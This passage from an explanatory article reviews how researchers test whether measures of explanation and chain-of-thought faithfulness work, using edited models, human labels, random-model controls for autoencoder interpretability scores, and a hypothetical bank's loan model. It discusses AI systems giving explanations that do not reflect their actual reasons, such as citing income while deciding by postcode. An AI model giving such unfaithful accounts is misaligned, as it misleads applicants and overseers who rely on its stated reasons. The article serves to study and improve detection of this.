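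Chan and colleagues made the unfaithful explanation in each pair by giving every word a random importance score, which can't reflect anything about the model. They made the other explanation with established highlighting methods such as LIME. They couldn't be certain that LIME was more faithful every time, but they proved that the estimate is off by less than ε if each pair is in the right order with a probability above 1 − ε.

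Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best, and measures that record only whether the answer flips did worst. Hsia and colleagues later used a wrapper to inflate both comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

Rejecting random highlights is an easy test, though. A measure could pass it and still give high scores to unfaithful explanations that sound sensible, such as "income too low", which are the ones that cause trouble. The test is also partly circular, because one of the established methods deletes each word and records the change in probability, which is nearly what comprehensiveness does. Part of the high score may therefore come from the similarity between the two procedures.

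### Same answer, different reasons

Random text doesn't work as an unfaithful explanation written in ordinary language, because nobody would mistake it for an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead edit two copies of a model so that they give the same answer for different reasons.

In the paper's example, one copy of the model is edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and the other to treat London as the capital. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the Berlin copy but not to the London copy, even though both copies give the same answer and the London copy's explanation would be equally absurd. Causal diagnosticity is how often a measure, when applied to one copy, scores that copy's explanation above the other's.

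The researchers built four tasks. In the main experiments, the "edit" was a new fact placed in the prompt with an instruction to use it. They also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's parameters.

| Task | Example | What differs between the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher in one and a lawyer in the other |
| Analogies | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? | Both cities are capitals in one, but only one of them is in the other |
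| Counting | How many items in a list belong to a given category? | What kind of thing some of the items are |
| Multi-step questions | Was the original James Bond actor born near the Washington Monument? | Sean Connery was born in India in one and in Germany in the other |

A model's explanations don't always mention an edited fact, so the researchers mostly used explanations written to fit the edits. An early version of the paper tested seven measures on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B: simulatability, the counterfactual test, CC-SHAP (which compares what influences the answer with what influences the explanation) and four tests that corrupt a chain of thought. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen, then Gemma.

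| Measure | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual test | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
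| Truncation ("early answering") | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

No measure scored significantly above 0.5 in all eight cases. The paraphrase test came closest, scoring slightly above 0.5 every time, but the difference was significant in only five cases. On the multi-step questions, no measure did significantly better than chance. Those scores are all multiples of 0.005, which suggests about 200 pairs, and with so few pairs a measure would need to score roughly 0.57 to be significantly above chance. The two explanations of a multi-step answer also share most of their wording and reasoning, so there is less difference for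 a measure to detect.

Some scores are well below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. On fact checking, the filler test picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% of the time for Gemma. Someone who validated the test on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would usually have drawn the wrong conclusion. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that some models react as much to how odd a damaged explanation looks as to the content it has lost.

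Larger models didn't settle the matter. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paraphrase test reached 0.936 on counting but fell to 0.396 on analogies.

### When a tie counts as a failure

The zeros in the table for simulatability and the counterfactual test come mostly from how the formula treats ties. It gives a point only when the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so a tie counts the same as a wrong choice. A measure that can return only a few values, such as pass or fail, will tie on most pairs.

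Suppose a pass-or-fail measure is tested on 100 pairs. It passes only the faithful explanation in three pairs, passes only the unfaithful one in one, and gives both the same verdict in the other 96. Its diagnosticity is 0.03, far below the 0.5 that random scores would get. If ties counted as half a point, it would be 0.03 + 0.48 = 0.51. The diagnosticity is low because the measure hardly ever distinguishes the two explanations, not because it often passes only the unfaithful one.

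The design makes ties on simulatability very likely. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so an observer who has to predict that answer will usually do equally well with either one.

The pass-or-fail truncation test produces ties because it records only whether the answer changes. The graded version breaks these ties by recording how far the answer's probability falls. For example, cutting the faithful explanation might lower the probability of "no" from 0.95 to 0.80, while cutting the unfaithful one lowers it from 0.95 to 0.90. The answer stays "no" both times, so the pass-or-fail test scores the two explanations equally. The graded test scores them 0.15 and 0.05, which correctly ranks the faithful explanation higher.

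These are the scores for Qwen.

| Test | Fact checking: pass or fail | Fact checking: graded | Multi-step: pass or fail | Multi-step: graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.030 | 0.752 | 0.060 | 0.490 |
| Filler | 0.008 | 0.824 | 0.050 | 0.515 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.074 | 0.493 | 0.085 | 0.440 |
| Paraphrase | 0.278 | 0.561 | 0.050 | 0.510 |

The gains are large, but most of them would have appeared even if the graded scores were random numbers. Random numbers rarely tie and get about 0.5, so 0.5 is the useful baseline. On fact checking, the truncation and filler tests are well above it. On the multi-step questions, the inserted-mistake test rose from 0.085 to 0.440, which is still no better than guessing.

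The published version of the paper gives half a point for a tie and drops the counterfactual test. It also grades the corruption tests differently. The early version used the size of the shift in probability in either direction, so an explanation could score highly because damaging it made the model more sure of its answer. The published version counts only a fall as a sign of faithfulness, and Zaman and Srivastava note that this choice has a significant impact on the results. Graded measures still generally beat pass-or-fail ones under the new rules, so that finding wasn't just an effect of the ties. But which measure looks best depends on the scoring rule, since the paraphrase test was the most reliable in the early version and the filler test is the best overall in the published one.

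### Did the edits work?

All of this assumes that each copy answers for the reason the researchers gave it. They checked this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. The Berlin copy should give the Berlin explanation a lower perplexity than the London one. This held for nearly every pair on fact checking and less often on counting and multi-step questions. It held for fewer than half of the pairs on analogies, probably because the edits contradicted very well-known facts about capital cities.

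That undermines the analogy column. Chan and colleagues' guarantee depends on how accurate the labels are, and if half the pairs might be in the wrong order, the error could be as large as 0.5.

It also casts doubt on CC-SHAP's scores there, which were 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen on chains of thought. The analogy explanations follow two fixed patterns, one about capitals and one about cities, and the faithful one always follows the city pattern. A measure that happened to rate sentences about cities higher would score close to 1 without detecting faithfulness, and one that rated sentences about capitals higher would score close to 0. In the Paris example, researchers can rule this out by applying the measure to both the Berlin and London copies, so that each explanation is the faithful one half the time. This doesn't work for the analogies, because Paris is a French city in both copies.

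The perplexity check is also limited, because low perplexity shows only that the model assigns a statement high probability, not that it used the statement to answer. When the edited fact is in the prompt, a model would assign it high probability either way.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT and report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the two sets of scores, which they take as a sign that the editing method makes little difference. The tie problem distorts this comparison too, because simulatability and the counterfactual test score near zero under both methods, and those points alone produce a high correlation. Without them, the correlation drops to about −0.4 on fact checking and 0.15 on counting, though it stays near 0.9 on analogies. The filler test's score on fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.459 with MEMIT, and to 0.475 when Qwen wrote its own explanations.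 So the best results for Qwen on the best-controlled task depended on having the facts in the prompt and explanations written to match them.

### Labels from tasks and from people

Without known cases, researchers can still check whether different measures improve together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to score well on one measure and then checked the others. Training on one corruption test improved another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic puzzles. About half would have improved by chance if the tests had nothing in common, so they overlap only a little. Training on the forgetting test, which removes a reasoning step from the model's parameters, improved the other scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases and 23 of 25.

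Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that the measures are valid. If training made a model depend more on the text before its answer, several corruption scores would rise together, even if the text had become no more accurate.

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) labelled 3,066 chains of thought from ten models as faithful or unfaithful, using problems designed so that the model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have carried out. Most measures performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one, with ties counting half. This is the same scale as diagnosticity. The highest scores were 0.70 for whole chains and 0.59 for single steps, achieved by different measures.

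A score of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds, because in one test a trivial baseline reached it without using the reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested the measures on about 1,300 chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It compared them with a baseline that uses the answer key to call a chain unfaithful whenever its final answer is wrong. Of the unfaithful chains, 69% had wrong answers, compared with 29% of the faithful ones, so the baseline scores 0.5 + (0.69 − 0.29)/2 = 0.70.

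The table uses the 633 chains with complete data to compare it with a measure that removes reasoning steps and records how much the answer's probability changes. The last column is for GPT-4o mini, a language model that read each chain and rated its faithfulness.

| Chains | Wrong-answer baseline | Step removal | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Correct answers only | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
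| Wrong answers only | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

None of the measures that use computation instead of a judge beat the baseline. Step removal did worse than chance because it gave its lowest scores to faithful chains with correct answers, where the model could probably fill in the missing step.

The judge's success is harder to interpret. It was given only the question, the options and the chain, so its rating is a text-only score and can't establish faithfulness. If the annotators also relied mainly on the text, the judge may have done well because its ratings and their labels both reflect how faithful the reasoning looks. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness also applies to human labels.

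Angdembay and colleagues found that the dataset's documentation had mixed up the codes for right and wrong answers, an error since corrected. Anyone who had followed the uncorrected version would have swapped the last two rows of the table.

### Controls that should score badly

Another way to test a measure is to remove what it is supposed to detect and see whether the score drops. For the forgetting test, that means making a model forget something irrelevant. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. According to Sun's summary, unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text could also change the scores substantially, so the scores may partly reflect side effects of the unlearning.

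The most drastic control is a model that has learned nothing. Researchers have used it on written descriptions of a model's parts, which several of the internal checks depend on. A neuron is a single number in the model's internal activity, and a feature is a pattern of activity, such as one found by a sparse autoencoder. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to describe neurons and score the descriptions:

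1. A language model sees passages of text marked with how active the neuron was at each word, and writes a description, such as "words about rent".
2. A model that has only the description predicts the neuron's activity at each word of a passage.
3. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

If the actual values for "her rent rose again" were 0, 8, 2 and 0, and the predictions were 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation would be about 0.97. Like simulatability, this is a prediction test, but it is applied to one part of a model instead of the model's answers.

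Predicting every value is expensive. In a cheaper version, a language model uses the description to predict whether marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI, a research group, put the cost of describing and scoring 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the score that takes less compute to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A random copy can't do anything useful with language, yet in many settings, especially with the larger models, its features scored about as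 well as the trained model's. Features scored near chance only in another control, where the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

The difference between the two controls suggests an explanation. A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers every time, so a feature can respond to the word "file" and nothing else. Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that such features are the easiest to describe and predict. One noted that all three features sampled from a random model in the paper's appendix were of this kind.

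In 2023, Anthropic tested a small random model and found many single-word features, but could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues' results fit this. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, where more abstract features are expected, while in random models it stayed low.

A high score can be correct even for a random network, because "responds to the word 'file'" can accurately describe part of one. But a high average score isn't evidence that researchers have found something the model learned. The version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 claims only that average scores can't show that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, not that they find nothing more.

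A low score is also ambiguous. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that the usual procedure mixes up the quality of the description with the quality of the feature. A feature with a clear meaning will score badly if the describing model misses that meaning.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for how well their features could be described, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did as well at targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73, compared with 0.72). The parts held near random values could still learn a little. In the baseline that came closest to full training, each pattern had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, which left room for a similarity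 of up to 0.6 to some other direction.

Their test with known answers is more damaging. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known patterns and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns, mainly the most common ones, and the other recovered 43%. An autoencoder would be most likely to miss a rare pattern, such as one for a particular side of town.

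### A trial for the bank

The bank could build its own known cases. It would train one version of its model to decide by income and another by postcode, and keep the applications that both versions refuse. To confirm that the training had worked, it would change the incomes and postcodes and see which version's decisions changed. This test is more direct than a perplexity check.

| Explanation | Income version | Postcode version |
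|---|---|---|
| "The income is too low" | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| "The postcode is in the wrong area" | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Each measure would score both explanations against both versions. A measure that always scores the more plausible explanation higher would be right about the income version and wrong about the postcode version, so its diagnosticity would be 0.5. Any other score based only on the text, such as its length, would also get 0.5. This would no longer be guaranteed when the bank moved on to explanations that the models wrote themselves, so it would have to calculate the results of these trivial baselines and require a measure to beat them.

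Real decisions rarely depend on income alone or postcode alone, so the bank should also train versions in which the postcode determines 10%, 50% or 90% of refusals. A good measure would score the explanation "the income is too low" steadily lower as that share rose. A pass-or-fail measure would show this decline only in an average over many applications, while a graded one might show it for a single refusal letter.

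Some measures need a judge to decide whether a phrase such as "local conditions" mentions the postcode. In Young's hint tests, changing the judge changed the ranking of the models, so the bank should use several judges, report the result for each, and count a measure as passing only if it passes with all of them.

The largest remaining doubt is whether a measure that detects a postcode rule planted by the bank would also detect the same bias if the model had picked it up from old loan records. The model might spread that bias over many small associations with jobs, rents and names, which the measure could miss. Sun raises the same concern about every existing set of labelled explanations, since the labels hold only for the tasks that produced them. The bank could plant the rule in three ways (an instruction in the prompt, direct training, and training on biased records) and keep only the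 measures that work on all three. Judging by the fact-checking results for Qwen, the filler test would already fail this requirement.
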